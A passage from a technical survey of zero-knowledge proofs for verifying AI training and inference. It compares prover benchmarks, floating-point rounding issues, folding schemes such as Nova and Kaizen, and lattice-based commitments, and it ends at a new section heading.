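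Of the six, Xia and colleagues could check only DeepProve's published speed under nearly the same conditions. They measured 57 tokens per minute on a 24-core CPU, while DeepProve's developers report 64. The zkLLM result from Xia and colleagues is harder to interpret. At 47.8 seconds per layer, 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, but zkLLM's developers report 13 minutes for a larger model. The version Xia and colleagues timed also doesn't tie the proof to the weights, so the proof would still pass if someone changed them. A version suitable for an audit would need further checks and take longer.

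Software improvements didn't help zkLLM much either. Four changes that should each have saved time together cut the proving time for one layer only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping intermediate data on the GPU saved 1.3 seconds, for example, but the bucket method for summing curve points added 1.3 seconds because it is inefficient for short sums.

### One transformer block with curves and with hashes

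Expander, a prover based on layered sumcheck, works with different commitment schemes. Xia and colleagues used it to prove the same transformer block with two curve-based schemes and a hash-based one, Orion.

| | Hyrax | KZG | Orion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 254 bits | 254 bits | 31 bits |
| Proving | 13.5 s | 14.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Verification | 5.8 s | 6.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Proof size | 0.96 MB | 0.90 MB | 6.56 MB |

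Commitment and opening took only 1.6–5.5% of the proving time with each of the three schemes. They took at most 0.8 seconds of a curve-based proof, but the hash-based proof was 4.2 to 4.9 seconds faster. More than four fifths of the speedup must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely from running sumcheck in the smaller field. A curve-based prover can't switch to that field, because the curve's security depends on large numbers. A trainer who chooses the hash-based scheme gets the speedup only if the model's arithmetic fits into 31 bits, which is harder for training than for inference.

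The comparison has other weaknesses. It uses a single block, which requires little commitment work, whereas a large model has billions of parameters to commit to. The three versions also differ in security level. Cryptographers broke Orion's original protocol, as described earlier, so the hash-based figures would need correcting if Expander's version doesn't include the fix.

The larger size of hash-based proofs could become a problem over a long run. If the trainer makes one proof per step and doesn't merge them, 100,000 steps of this block alone would produce 656 GB of hash-based proofs or 90 to 96 GB of curve-based ones.

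### From one fine-tuning step to a full training run

The ratio of a thousand comes from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoRA*. They proved fine-tuning steps on a single training example for six language models, using one 80 GB A100 GPU. Proving time ranged from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter OPT model. Verification took less than four seconds. Committing to the models took another 156 to 554 seconds, but the trainer can reuse most of that work because the base weights don't change during this kind of fine-tuning.

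Liao and colleagues say proving is about 1,000 times slower than plain fine-tuning. However, they report 122 seconds for proving and 0.89 seconds for fine-tuning with the 3-billion-parameter model, a ratio of only 137. Xia and colleagues report higher ratios for the same prover with a 7-billion-parameter model, from 5,000 at 64 tokens to 11,100 at 2,048 tokens.

The plain measurement behind the highest ratio must cover less than the whole model. That ratio, 11,100, implies that the plain step took 253/11,100 seconds, or 23 milliseconds, but the forward pass alone needs about 2.9 × 10¹³ operations, which would take 92 milliseconds at an A100's peak rate of 312 trillion per second. A realistic time for the whole step is 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, which would give a ratio between about 500 and 1,300 if the 253 seconds also cover the whole model.

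The slowdown reported for zkLLM, by contrast, seems too low. Xia and colleagues put it at 249 times for proving one layer with 2,048 tokens, which implies that the layer takes 0.19 seconds to run without a proof. All 32 layers together should take about that long, so the slowdown for a whole forward pass would be close to 8,000 times.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,384 GPUs for 60 days. If proving takes 1,000 times as much GPU time as training, the same GPUs would need about 164 years to prove the run. Finishing the proof in 60 days would take 16.4 million GPUs. With the original GPUs, the proof would take 22 years at a ratio of 137 and about 1,800 years at a ratio of 11,100.

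Besides the uncertain ratio, this extrapolation is rough for several reasons, which don't all point the same way.

- Full training changes every weight at every step, so the trainer can't reuse the commitment to the base model. For the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, committing again at each step would raise the cost from 249 to 803 seconds.
- A step in a large run processes thousands of examples, not one. This spreads the cost of committing to and opening the weights over much more work.
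- Newer GPUs have gained most of their speed in low-precision matrix arithmetic, which these provers barely use, so the ratio may be higher on newer hardware.
- None of the measurements include sending the witness between GPUs. The 2.9 terabytes of memory mentioned in the first section were for one step on a single example.

If the trainer stores the weights and data for each step, different GPUs can prove different steps at the same time. *zkDL* and Kaizen also combine many steps into one proof, but the prover still has to rebuild each step in a finite field.

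A hash-based prover that kept the one-third reduction seen on the single block would still need about 11 million GPUs to prove the run in 60 days. For full pretraining, the choice between pairing-based and hash-based provers matters much less than the computation both require. Liang and colleagues avoid most of that computation by testing only the finished checkpoint. A trainer could also prove a random sample of steps. Proving one in a thousand would take about as much computation as the training run itself.

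### Attestable's claim for a 31-billion-parameter model

Attestable claims to have proved inference for Gemma 4 at 53 tokens per second, which suggests a much smaller overhead. That is 0.019 seconds per token, compared with 0.39 for zkLLM on a model less than half the size, although Attestable used a faster GPU, an H100. If this rate covers the full sequence of about 16,000 tokens, the proof took roughly five minutes.

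The company labels these figures alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which reviews them as of August 2026. The company's technical post gives verification times of 157 to 648 milliseconds but no total proving time or memory requirement. The input is limited to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model supports.

Attestable claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum attacks. Nobody outside the company can check either claim, because the post doesn't name the proof system or give its field, its number of queries or any soundness analysis. The proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 MiB, which would fit a hash-based system but isn't good evidence of one, since DeepProve's curve-based proofs are 13 to 18 MB. noze also found no public program that a third party could use to repeat the benchmark.

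The claim, even if correct, is about inference. A training proof also has to cover the backward pass and the weight updates, with enough precision to represent small updates. Attestable converts the inputs of matrix multiplications to integers, which may work for a finished model but not for the training run that produced it.

### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

A fixed-point proof doesn't match a training run that GPUs carried out in floating point, because the two kinds of arithmetic round differently. In floating point, the spacing between representable numbers grows with their size. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, and 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

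Rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of its additions, whereas a sum in a finite field is the same in any order. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually keep sums in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens at larger numbers. A different chip or software version may add the numbers in a different order and end up with slightly different weights.

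Proving a floating-point run exactly would require equations for every rounding step and a fixed order for every sum. For each addition, the proof would have to cover comparing the two exponents, shifting one number, adding, and rounding, whereas adding in a finite field takes one operation.

Xia and colleagues suggest training or running models in integer formats that suit both the GPU and the proof. The GPU's matrix units could then produce the witness as they run, removing much of the work of rebuilding it. DeepProve's developers found that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. It is not yet known whether this also works for training large ones.

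### Proving that a result is close enough

A trainer could prove that a result lies close to the exact one instead of proving a rounded calculation exactly, but not with ordinary sumcheck. Suppose a claimed sum is too high by 1, and the auditor tolerates errors of up to 0.001 in the final check. In the first round, the trainer sends the honest polynomial plus 1/2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 too much, matching the false claim. Whatever point the auditor picks, the next claim is too high by only 1/2. If the trainer repeats this each round, the error shrinks to 1/1024 after ten rounds and the auditor accepts.

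In a finite field this trick fails because no error is smaller than another, and the final check requires exact equality. With real numbers, the auditor has to set the final tolerance low enough that the shrunken error still exceeds it.

Bitan and several co-authors presented a sumcheck for approximate arithmetic at Eurocrypt 2026 and proved limits on how far a cheater can shrink the error. They left open how to extend the sumcheck to whole circuits. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for circuits of additions and multiplications over the complex numbers. The auditor always accepts an honest result within Δ₀ of the exact output, and almost always rejects one that is more than Δ away. All random challenges lie on the unit circle, where the size of the errors can be controlled, and the tolerances are calculated backward from the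 last check.

The gap between Δ₀ and Δ is a problem for training because the gap that Das and colleagues prove sufficient, measured in binary digits, grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. For a circuit with 100 layers and 2⁴⁰ gates, and a one in four chance of missing an error, their formula gives about 56,000 digits if its unspecified constant is 1. The true requirement may be much lower. But if Δ₀ had to cover ordinary 16-bit rounding, a Δ chosen by this formula would be far too large to be useful to the auditor.

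The zero-knowledge version doesn't need elliptic curves, since it can be built from any one-way function, such as a suitable hash. But its messages grow roughly in proportion to the length of the witness, so it isn't succinct. It would also have to approximate softmax and similar functions with additions and multiplications.

A tolerance also lets a cheating trainer alter the weights slightly at every step. If each weight may be off by 0.0001 per step, a trainer could shift a weight by as much as 10 over 100,000 steps. The auditor would need a limit on the error over the whole run, which proving each step separately doesn't provide.

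## Proving long training runs step by step with recursion and folding

A trainer who proves 100,000 steps separately has to send 100,000 proofs, and none of them limits the rounding error or the computation of the whole run. With *incrementally verifiable computation* (IVC), the trainer instead keeps one proof that covers all steps so far and updates it after each step. The early method that needs the least computation merges the statements about different steps before proving anything, but it relies on elliptic curves because it has to add commitments. Hash-based methods can also merge statements, but each merge takes more computation.

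### What the chain carries from step to step

In IVC, a fixed function F takes the current state and some private input and returns the next state. After i steps, the trainer has a proof that i applications of F lead from the starting state to the current one. Neither the size of the proof nor the time to check it depends on i. For training, the private input is the batch, and the state contains:

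- a fingerprint of the weights
- a fingerprint of the optimizer's internal values, such as running averages of past gradients
- the step number, which determines the learning rate and the batch
- a counter of operations.

If each step of the one-weight model counts as six operations, the weight, step number and counter go from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 6) and then (3, 2, 12). The auditor receives only the last state and its proof, and checks that 12 is below the limit.

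The trainer can tamper with anything that passes from one step to the next but is missing from the state. If the state omits the optimizer's averages, for example, the trainer could reset them between steps. The state can also include a running total of rounding errors, which would limit the slow drift described in the previous section. A small early error could still grow during later steps, even if the trainer computes those steps exactly.

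The simplest way to build the chain is *full recursion*. Each new proof shows that the current step is correct and that the verifier accepted the previous proof, so the trainer has to write the verifier as equations and prove them at every step. *Accumulation* postpones the part of that verification that takes the most computation. Each step adds its unfinished checks to a running claim, which the auditor checks once at the end. *Proof-Carrying Data without Succinct Arguments* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2020) showed that the proofs for individual steps don't have to be short. With *folding*, the trainer merges the statement about each new step into a running statement of the same size and proves only the final statement.

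### Nova's fold of two steps

*Nova*, by Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, introduced folding for equations of the same form as in Groth16. These equations can be written as AZ ∘ BZ = CZ, where Z is the list of all variables, the matrices A, B and C hold the weights of the three sums in each equation, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

Take the single equation weight × input = prediction. Suppose that in one step the weight 2 and the input 1 give 2, and in the next the weight 3 and the input 2 give 6. To merge the two steps, the auditor picks a random number r, say 2, and the trainer adds r times the second step's values to the first step's. This gives the weight 8, the input 5 and the prediction 14. But 8·5 is 40, so the merged values don't satisfy the equation.

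Nova therefore relaxes the equations to AZ ∘ BZ = u·CZ + E, with an extra number u and an error vector E. An ordinary step has u = 1 and E = 0. For the merged variables Z = Z₁ + rZ₂, the left side is

AZ ∘ BZ = AZ₁ ∘ BZ₁ + r(AZ₁ ∘ BZ₂ + AZ₂ ∘ BZ₁) + r²(AZ₂ ∘ BZ₂).

With u = u₁ + ru₂, the first part of the right side is

u·CZ = u₁CZ₁ + r(u₁CZ₂ + u₂CZ₁) + r²u₂CZ₂.

Both original statements satisfy the relaxed equations, so subtracting the second line from the first leaves

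E = E₁ + rT + r²E₂, with T = AZ₁ ∘ BZ₂ + AZ₂ ∘ BZ₁ − u₁CZ₂ − u₂CZ₁.

T is called the *cross term*. In the example, T = 2·2 + 3·1 − 6 − 2 = −1. The merged statement has u = 3 and E = −2, and it holds because 8·5 = 3·14 − 2.

The trainer has to commit to T before it learns r. Suppose it falsely claims that the second prediction was 7. The merged equation then requires E = −2r − r², so T would have to be −2 − r. Any T the trainer commits to works for at most one nonzero r, and in a field of about 2²⁵⁵ elements the chance of drawing that r is negligible.

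### Why Nova needs commitments that add up

The equations for the next step have to check this merge, but they would become far too large if they contained all of Z and E. They therefore use only commitments. If W is the private part of Z and square brackets stand for a commitment, the check is

[W] = [W₁] + r[W₂] and [E] = [E₁] + r[T] + r²[E₂].

Pedersen commitments allow such sums. If we leave out the blinding, the commitments to the two weights are 2G and 3G, and they combine to 2G + 2·3G = 8G, which commits to the merged weight. Merkle roots can't be combined this way, because adding hashes doesn't give the hash of the sum.

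A new step has E₂ = 0, so the check needs only two multiplications of curve points, or about 10,000 equations in total. Kothapalli and colleagues report that this is less than a tenth of what full recursion with Groth16 adds to each step, and less than a hundredth of what it adds with Fractal, a hash-based system. For steps of about a million equations, one fold takes about a second on a 16-core machine. At the end, the trainer makes an ordinary succinct proof of the running statement, which takes about 25 seconds and shrinks the result to 8–9 KB. The trainer should send only this compressed proof, because the uncompressed one doesn't hide the private data.

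Nova on its own is too slow for large networks. At a microsecond per equation, folding the 69 billion equations for the earlier 4096×4096 matrix product would take 19 hours. Later schemes are more flexible or faster. HyperNova handles equations that multiply more than two factors, and ProtoStar also handles lookup tables. Mova, by Dimitriou, Garreta and colleagues, avoids committing to E and T, which makes its prover five to ten times faster than Nova's if the private values are small. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses Mira, a pairing-based accumulation scheme, to merge the proofs for different parts of a single inference.

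All these schemes add together commitments that rely on elliptic curves, and Shor's algorithm would break those commitments. In the false prediction example, a trainer who used it to find the discrete logarithms between the base points could commit to any T, learn that r is 2, and then open the commitment as the required −4. Folding doesn't depend on curves, though, because lattice-based commitments can also be added together, and they have no known quantum attack.

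### Kaizen's chain of gradient-descent proofs

Kaizen, the training prover that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), avoids writing out matrix products as separate equations.

1. The trainer runs one iteration of gradient descent on a small batch from a committed dataset and commits to the new weights.
2. It proves the iteration with a layered sumcheck protocol adapted to gradient descent.
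3. It combines this proof with the proof for all earlier iterations, so that the new proof covers the whole run so far. The trainer doesn't have to decide in advance how many iterations there will be.

Kaizen also uses *aggregatable* polynomial commitments, which let the trainer combine openings from different iterations and so reduce the work of recursion. For VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, and batches of 16 images, proving takes 15 minutes per iteration. This is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs, with 27 times less memory overhead. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many iterations it covers.

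Proving 100,000 iterations one after another would take almost three years. The extended version of the paper also tests tree-shaped recursion, which merges proofs in pairs. A trainer who has saved the state after every iteration could then prove many iterations on different machines and merge the proofs in 17 rounds.

Unlike most of the neural-network provers covered so far, Kaizen uses a hash-based commitment, which Hirner, Krieger and colleagues identify as Orion in *Orion's Ascent*. Kaizen should therefore withstand quantum attacks if the equations that verify earlier proofs also avoid elliptic curves. But the attacks on Orion's original protocol described earlier don't need a quantum computer, so an auditor would have to check that Kaizen's version isn't vulnerable to them.

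Committing is also the slowest part of Kaizen, because the weights and intermediate values change at every iteration. Hirner and colleagues found that Orion's software takes about 14 seconds to commit to 16.8 million values on a server CPU, including about ten seconds for encoding.

### Step proofs for fine-tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents VFT, which applies the same idea to low-rank fine-tuning of language models. Each step proof shows that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradients are correct within a tolerance, and that the AdamW optimizer updated its averages and the model's weights by its declared rule. The trainer merges the step proofs into one proof per pass through the data, then merges those into a single proof for the run. The proof for each pass also enforces quotas, such as a maximum number of examples in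 one language.

Akgül and colleagues report that each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove for inputs of 2,048 tokens. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to verify. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours, plus the time for 999 merges in ten rounds. VeriLoRA's steps take several times as long to prove. The two systems are hard to compare, though, because Xia and colleagues list VFT's model size as not reported and its hardware as two to four GPUs instead of one.

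VFT makes a complete proof for every step and then proves that pairs of proofs are valid. This is full recursion in the sense used here, although Akgül and colleagues call the merging "folding". They say that the recursion uses either a matched pair of elliptic curves or a proof system with built-in support for recursion. Only the second option could resist Shor's algorithm. Even then, a trainer with a quantum computer could falsify the quota counts, because VFT commits to the counters with Pedersen or KZG commitments.

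The description of VFT also defines the model's fingerprint in two incompatible ways. The first is a hash of the current weights. The second is a hash of the previous fingerprint together with the latest update, so two runs that reach the same weights by different paths end with different fingerprints. An auditor can check a released model only against the first kind.

### Chains built from hashes

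A trainer can chain hash-based proofs by full recursion, as RISC Zero does with its segment proofs. The extra work comes from recomputing Merkle paths inside the proof. The 128-query opening estimated earlier involves 9,216 path hashes. If each takes about 300 equations with Poseidon, the total is about 2.8 million equations, compared with 10,000 for a fold in Nova. This overhead is large for a step with a million equations of its own, but much smaller relative to a training step of a large model.

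Hash-based accumulation avoids most of this verification. *Accumulation Without Homomorphism* replaces the sum of commitments with spot checks on encoded data. In the earlier Ligero example, the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) have the encodings (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) modulo 5. Merging the rows with r = 3 gives (1, 1), whose encoding is (1, 2, 3, 4, 0). The trainer commits to all three encodings with Merkle trees and opens the same random position in each. At the third position, the values are 2, 2 and 3, which pass the check because 2 + 3·2 equals 3 modulo 5.

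Spot checks can miss a few wrong positions, and the misses from successive merges add up. At rate 1/4, unique decoding works only up to 37.5% errors, so if each merge could leave 1% of the positions wrong, the guarantee would run out after 37 merges in a row. Detecting errors as rare as 1% with 128 bits of security would also take about 8,800 queries per merge, compared with 189 for unique decoding. The scheme therefore allows only a limited number of accumulation steps in a row, but a tree that merges proofs in pairs can cover 100,000 training steps with a depth of only 17.

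Two later schemes remove the limit. ARC does so for Reed–Solomon codes. The other scheme is WARP, from *Linear-Time Accumulation Schemes* (Bünz, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025). Its prover time grows in proportion to the size of the step, and its verifier time grows with the logarithm of that size. The opened values become additional claims about the merged data, and the next merge must carry these claims forward, so small errors don't build up. Bünz and colleagues prove WARP secure in the random oracle model and describe it as plausibly post-quantum.

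The trainer still has to encode and hash every step's data, and Xia and colleagues list no training prover that uses ARC or WARP. In *Why accumulation schemes*, Fenzi (2025) gives Ethereum as the motivation. Its more than a million validators sign with elliptic curves, and those signatures can be added together, but their hash-based replacements can't.

### How far the guarantee reaches back

An auditor who checks only the final proof relies on every proof in the chain. Suppose a trainer has stolen a model with the weight 3 and can forge a single proof. The trainer forges a proof that (3, 2, 12) follows from (0, 0, 0), then honestly performs one step to the weight 3.5 and proves it with unmodified software. The auditor accepts the state (3.5, 3, 18), although the trainer invented everything before the last step. A trainer could insert a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in the same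 way, with the counter at 12 operations.

Switching to hash-based proofs halfway through the run doesn't protect against quantum attacks if the first new proof only shows that the last curve-based proof was valid. An attacker with a quantum computer can forge that old proof and build a valid hash-based chain on top of it. To prevent this, the trainer would have to prove the earlier steps again with hash-based proofs.

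Separate proofs for each step wouldn't stop such an attacker either, because one false step can lead from honest weights to stolen ones. But the auditor would have a fingerprint of every intermediate state and could ask the trainer to rerun any step. A trainer who uses IVC can provide the same list of fingerprints. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, the list takes 3.2 MB for 100,000 steps.

Long chains also weaken the guarantee that the trainer knows the whole history. In Nova's security proof, the extractor recovers two merged witnesses by running the trainer until it has three accepted folds with different values of r. To go back another step, it must treat this entire procedure as a new trainer and run that three times. Counting only these repetitions, a chain of n steps takes 3ⁿ runs. For 100,000 steps, that number has almost 48,000 digits, so the extractor is no longer efficient and the theorem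 gives no guarantee. Kothapalli and colleagues therefore prove knowledge soundness only for a constant number of steps. They add that nobody knows of an attack that exploits the depth of recursion.

Merging in a tree greatly reduces the problem. With 17 levels, the same count gives about 129 million runs, which would reduce security by about 27 bits. Trees like those in Kaizen and VFT therefore have this advantage as well as letting the trainer prove steps in parallel.

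The extractor for a hash-based proof can avoid these repeated runs by reading the witness from the trainer's hash queries, but only if the hash is a random oracle outside the proof. In a recursive chain, the equations for each step have to recompute the challenges or Merkle paths of the previous step, so they must contain the hash function's code, which a random oracle doesn't have. Kothapalli and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that their folding scheme stays secure with a concrete hash function, and chains of hash-based proofs need a similar assumption. The quantum security theorems described earlier cover the individual proofs and reductions, but an auditor who relies on a hash-based chain must also assume that it stays secure when each proof verifies the previous one.

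## Lattice-based proofs as a third option

Folding schemes like Nova could resist quantum attackers by replacing their elliptic-curve commitments with lattice-based ones, which can also be added together. But lattice-based commitments bind the trainer only if the committed numbers are small, so the proof must also show that they are.

### Ajtai's commitment

The trainer commits to a list of numbers s by computing c = As modulo q, where A is a random public matrix with many more columns than rows. The idea dates to Miklós Ajtai's work in 1996. The parties can derive A from the hash of a public phrase, so the setup has no trapdoor.

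Let A have the single row (17, 42, 60) and let q = 101. To commit to the weights (2, 3, 1), the trainer computes 17·2 + 42·3 + 60·1 = 220 and sends the remainder modulo 101, which is 18. But the list (7, 0, 0) also gives 18, since 17·7 = 119, and anyone can find such alternatives with linear algebra. The auditor therefore accepts only openings with small entries, say from 0 to 3.

In an example this small, even that rule fails, because (1, 1, 1) also gives 18. Subtracting it from (2, 3, 1) leaves (1, 2, 0), a short list that A turns into 0. Any two short openings of the same commitment produce such a list. A trainer who can cheat can therefore solve the *short integer solution* problem (SIS), which Ngoc Khanh Nguyen defines in *Towards Fast Verification* as finding a short nonzero s with As = 0 for a random A. Such lists exist in real schemes too, because there are far more short lists than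 possible commitments, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently.

The solutions of As = 0 form a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Shor's algorithm finds hidden exponents, and this problem has none. An attacker can find the whole lattice with linear algebra, but finding a short vector in it is hard. The best known quantum methods reduce the exponent of the running time by only about an eighth. In 400 dimensions, that means roughly 2¹⁰³ steps instead of 2¹¹⁷, ignoring smaller factors.

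Ajtai commitments can be added like Pedersen commitments. The list (1, 0, 2) has the commitment 36. Merging it into (2, 3, 1) with r = 2 gives (4, 3, 5), whose commitment is 18 + 2·36 = 90. However, the entries 4 and 5 exceed the limit of 3.

Practical schemes use polynomials instead of single numbers. Multiplying by 3 + 5X modulo X² + 1 is equivalent to multiplying by the matrix with rows (3, −5) and (5, 3), so two numbers determine four entries. With polynomials modulo X⁶⁴ + 1, 64 numbers determine 4,096 entries, which makes A smaller and the multiplication faster. Cryptographers call this version of the problem *Module-SIS*.

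The plain commitment isn't hiding, because an auditor can test the guess (2, 3, 1) by computing its commitment, 18. arnaucube's *Notes on Labrador, a lattice-based SNARK scheme* describes a remedy, which is to append a short random vector to s. With enough randomness, even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing. Many practical schemes use less randomness and rely on a second lattice problem for secrecy, so an attacker who solved that problem decades later could read old weights. A properly blinded Pedersen commitment doesn't have this weakness.

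### LaBRADOR and Greyhound

*LaBRADOR* (Beullens and Seiler, 2023) presents a proof system built around dot products of short vectors. For example, a trainer's claim that the row (1, 2) times the column (2, 1) is 4 is a claim about such a dot product.

1. The trainer commits to s₁ = (1, 2) and s₂ = (2, 1), and to the dot products s₁·s₁ = 5, s₁·s₂ = 4 and s₂·s₂ = 5.
2. The auditor sends two small random numbers, say 1 and 2.
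3. The trainer answers with z = s₁ + 2s₂ = (5, 4).
4. The auditor checks that z·z = 41 equals 5 + 2·2·4 + 4·5, and that the commitments to s₁ and s₂ combine to a commitment to z.

If the trainer had claimed 5 instead of 4, the sum in step 4 would be 45. The auditor also has to check that s₁ and s₂ are short, so it asks for a few hundred sums of their entries, each with random signs and about half the entries left out. If the vectors are long, some of these sums will almost certainly be large.

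The answer z is half as long as the two original vectors together. The auditor's final check is a claim about dot products, so instead of sending z and the other messages, the trainer can treat them as a new witness and run the protocol again. According to zkSecurity, six or seven repetitions work best. The published proof size for about a million equations is 58 KB. But the auditor's work grows in proportion to the size of the witness, which makes LaBRADOR on its own impractical for billions of weights.

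Greyhound, published in 2024, reduces this work. Like Hyrax, it arranges N coefficients in a square table, and the auditor's work grows with √N. For a 4096×4096 matrix, √N is 4,096, and for 13 billion weights it is about 114,000. The trainer uses LaBRADOR to prove the remaining claim. zkSecurity gives a proof size of around 50 KB. It also points out that Greyhound is a polynomial commitment, not a complete proof system, so developers can plug it into most existing provers. *Hachi* (Nguyen, O'Rourke and Zhang, 2026) reports verification 12.5 times as fast as Greyhound's. Like WHIR, its scheme directly handles polynomials in many variables.

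One reason Beullens and Seiler gave for using lattices was that the proofs are smaller than those of hash-based STARKs. That advantage has shrunk since 2023. Greyhound's 50 KB proof is about a tenth of the 541 KB estimated earlier for opening the same matrix with FRI, but WHIR's published proof size for four million coefficients was already down to 63 KiB. WHIR's proofs would be larger with fully proven parameters.

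### Keeping vectors short through many folds

Folding makes the vector entries grow. If entries start between 0 and 3 and r is at most 2, adding one new step raises the largest possible entry from 3 to 9. Each further step adds 6, so after 100,000 steps the entries could reach about 600,000, which is still far below a 64-bit modulus. In a tree, where merged vectors are merged again, the limit triples at every level and reaches about 390 million after 17 levels.

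A dishonest trainer is harder to deal with, because a short merged vector doesn't prove that the original vectors were short. Suppose the new step contains the entry 51, far above the limit. With r = 2 it contributes 102, which is 1 modulo 101, so the merged vector looks short. In early lattice versions of the inner-product argument, the length bound that the security proof could guarantee grew by a factor of 12d³ per round, where d is the degree of the ring's polynomial. For d = 64 this factor is about three million, so after three rounds the bound would exceed a 64-bit modulus.

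*LatticeFold* (Boneh and Chen, 2024) presented the first folding scheme based on Module-SIS. It splits long vectors into short pieces and uses sumcheck to prove that the pieces are short. In the toy example, the trainer splits (4, 3, 5) into its binary digits, (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with the commitments 1, 42 and 77. The auditor checks that 1 + 2·42 + 4·77 = 393 equals 90 modulo 101, where 90 is the commitment to the merged list. The trainer then uses sumcheck to prove that every entry b satisfies b² = b, which only 0 and 1 do. Because the vectors are short again after each fold, the trainer can keep folding indefinitely.

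Boneh and Chen (2025) acknowledge in *LatticeFold+* that these splits slow the prover down. Their second scheme proves the range of the numbers without splitting them into bits. *Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) goes further by checking only the new vector in each fold, not the accumulated one. The accumulated vector then grows by a fixed amount per fold, as in the example with 6 per step, so the scheme allows only a limited number of folds. Its reported proofs are about 30 KB, roughly a tenth the size of LatticeFold+'s.

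*PikkuFold* (Osadnik, August 2026) reduced the data for one fold to 5.5 KB, not counting the commitments to the new inputs, with a prover about as fast as earlier ones. It replaces Cyclo's range proofs with random sums like those in LaBRADOR. Small messages matter in a chain because the equations for the next step have to check them, even though the auditor never receives them.

LatticeFold needs only 64-bit numbers, but it expresses the computation in polynomials, which makes sumcheck slower. *Neo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2025) avoids this slowdown by running sumcheck over a small extension of an ordinary prime field, such as Goldilocks, where p = 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1. Neo still requires the trainer to apply identical equations to many values in parallel, which may suit a neural network layer better than a general program. Its successor, *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026), removes this requirement.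 Nguyen and Setty argue that hash-based schemes such as ARC need many more equations to verify each fold.

### Quantised neural networks

Committing to small integers with a lattice takes little computation, because multiplying a column of A by 0 or 1 means skipping it or adding it once. In Neo, the work is proportional to the number of bits. Committing to a list of 32-bit values takes 32 times as much work as committing to a list of bits, according to the abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025). At that rate, 8-bit weights would take a quarter of the work of 32-bit ones, and the 12-bit integers that DeepProve's developers found adequate for small language models would take three eighths.

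A hash-based prover gets no such saving, because encoding turns even tiny weights into full-size field elements. Researchers at the software company Nethermind found that, for vectors of 65,536 elements, an Ajtai commitment took half as long as a Keccak-based Merkle tree when the entries were small, but two to three times as long when they were large. Curve-based commitments also take less work for small numbers, as the 16-bit example in the section on proving costs showed, so lattices have this advantage mainly over hashes.

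Training suits lattice-based proofs less well than inference does, because it often needs larger integers. The lookup check described earlier also uses inverses such as 1/(β + 2), which are random-looking, full-size numbers even when the value being looked up is tiny. If the prover commits to them in a 64-bit field, each inverse takes about eight times as much work as an 8-bit weight. Commitments are also only part of the prover's work, as the timings of existing provers showed.

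Xia and colleagues call lattice-based systems "an emerging post-quantum alternative" but describe none of the nine neural-network provers in their overview as lattice-based. Boneh and Chen's slides on *LatticeFold & its Applications to Succinct Proof Systems* list verifiable machine learning as an application but don't present a prover for it. Lattice Jolt, the a16z system mentioned earlier, could prove a training step, but only as instructions for a virtual processor, which works poorly for large matrix products.

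### Young assumptions and young software

The polynomial structure that makes these schemes fast might also help an attacker. For some lattices with even more structure, quantum algorithms can already find moderately short vectors efficiently, though not nearly short enough to break a commitment. ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2024, also depends on Module-SIS for its security, so many cryptographers are looking for attacks. They haven't found one, but this is only partial evidence that folding schemes are secure, because those schemes often have to tolerate longer vectors, and SIS gets easier as the permitted length grows. Cryptographers have also built a folding scheme on SIS without the extra structure, which removes the worry about structure but gives up the savings from polynomials.

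Confidence in lattices could change faster than confidence in hashing. In April 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for a related lattice problem. Readers found an error within about a week, and he withdrew the claim. The parameters are also still changing. According to Osadnik, earlier schemes used heuristic parameters for their random sums, and PikkuFold replaces these with proven constants. A trainer who had archived a proof made with the old parameters would have to check whether they meet the new bounds.

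Lattice-based proofs still need Fiat-Shamir when the auditor isn't present. The quantum security theorems for hash-based proofs don't carry over directly, because their extractor reads the committed data from the trainer's hash queries, and an Ajtai commitment involves no hash queries. A folding chain usually has to include the Fiat-Shamir hash in its own equations, which raises the concern about programs that predict their own challenges. Binyi Chen's Symphony scheme keeps that hash out of the recursive equations. The trainer still derives the challenges from a hash that a malicious program could contain, although the podcast Zero Knowledge describes Symphony as ruling out the attack.

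Secrecy needs more work too. SuperNeo's folding messages leak information about the witnesses, and the first version that hides the witnesses works only in live exchanges between prover and verifier, so a trainer could not yet use it for an archived proof about secret weights.

Most of the available code is experimental. Greyhound has a Rust implementation, and the company Ingonyama has announced support for it in its ICICLE library. Nethermind has written a Rust version of LaBRADOR and a prototype of both LatticeFold schemes, but warns that the prototype has not had careful code review and is not ready for production. The prototype's speed figures are also hard to compare with others. Nethermind's *Latticefold and lattice based operations performance report* first gave times from a slow rented server, and the results improved fourfold on a desktop Intel i7-12700F.

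## Hashed training records checked by sampling instead of full proofs

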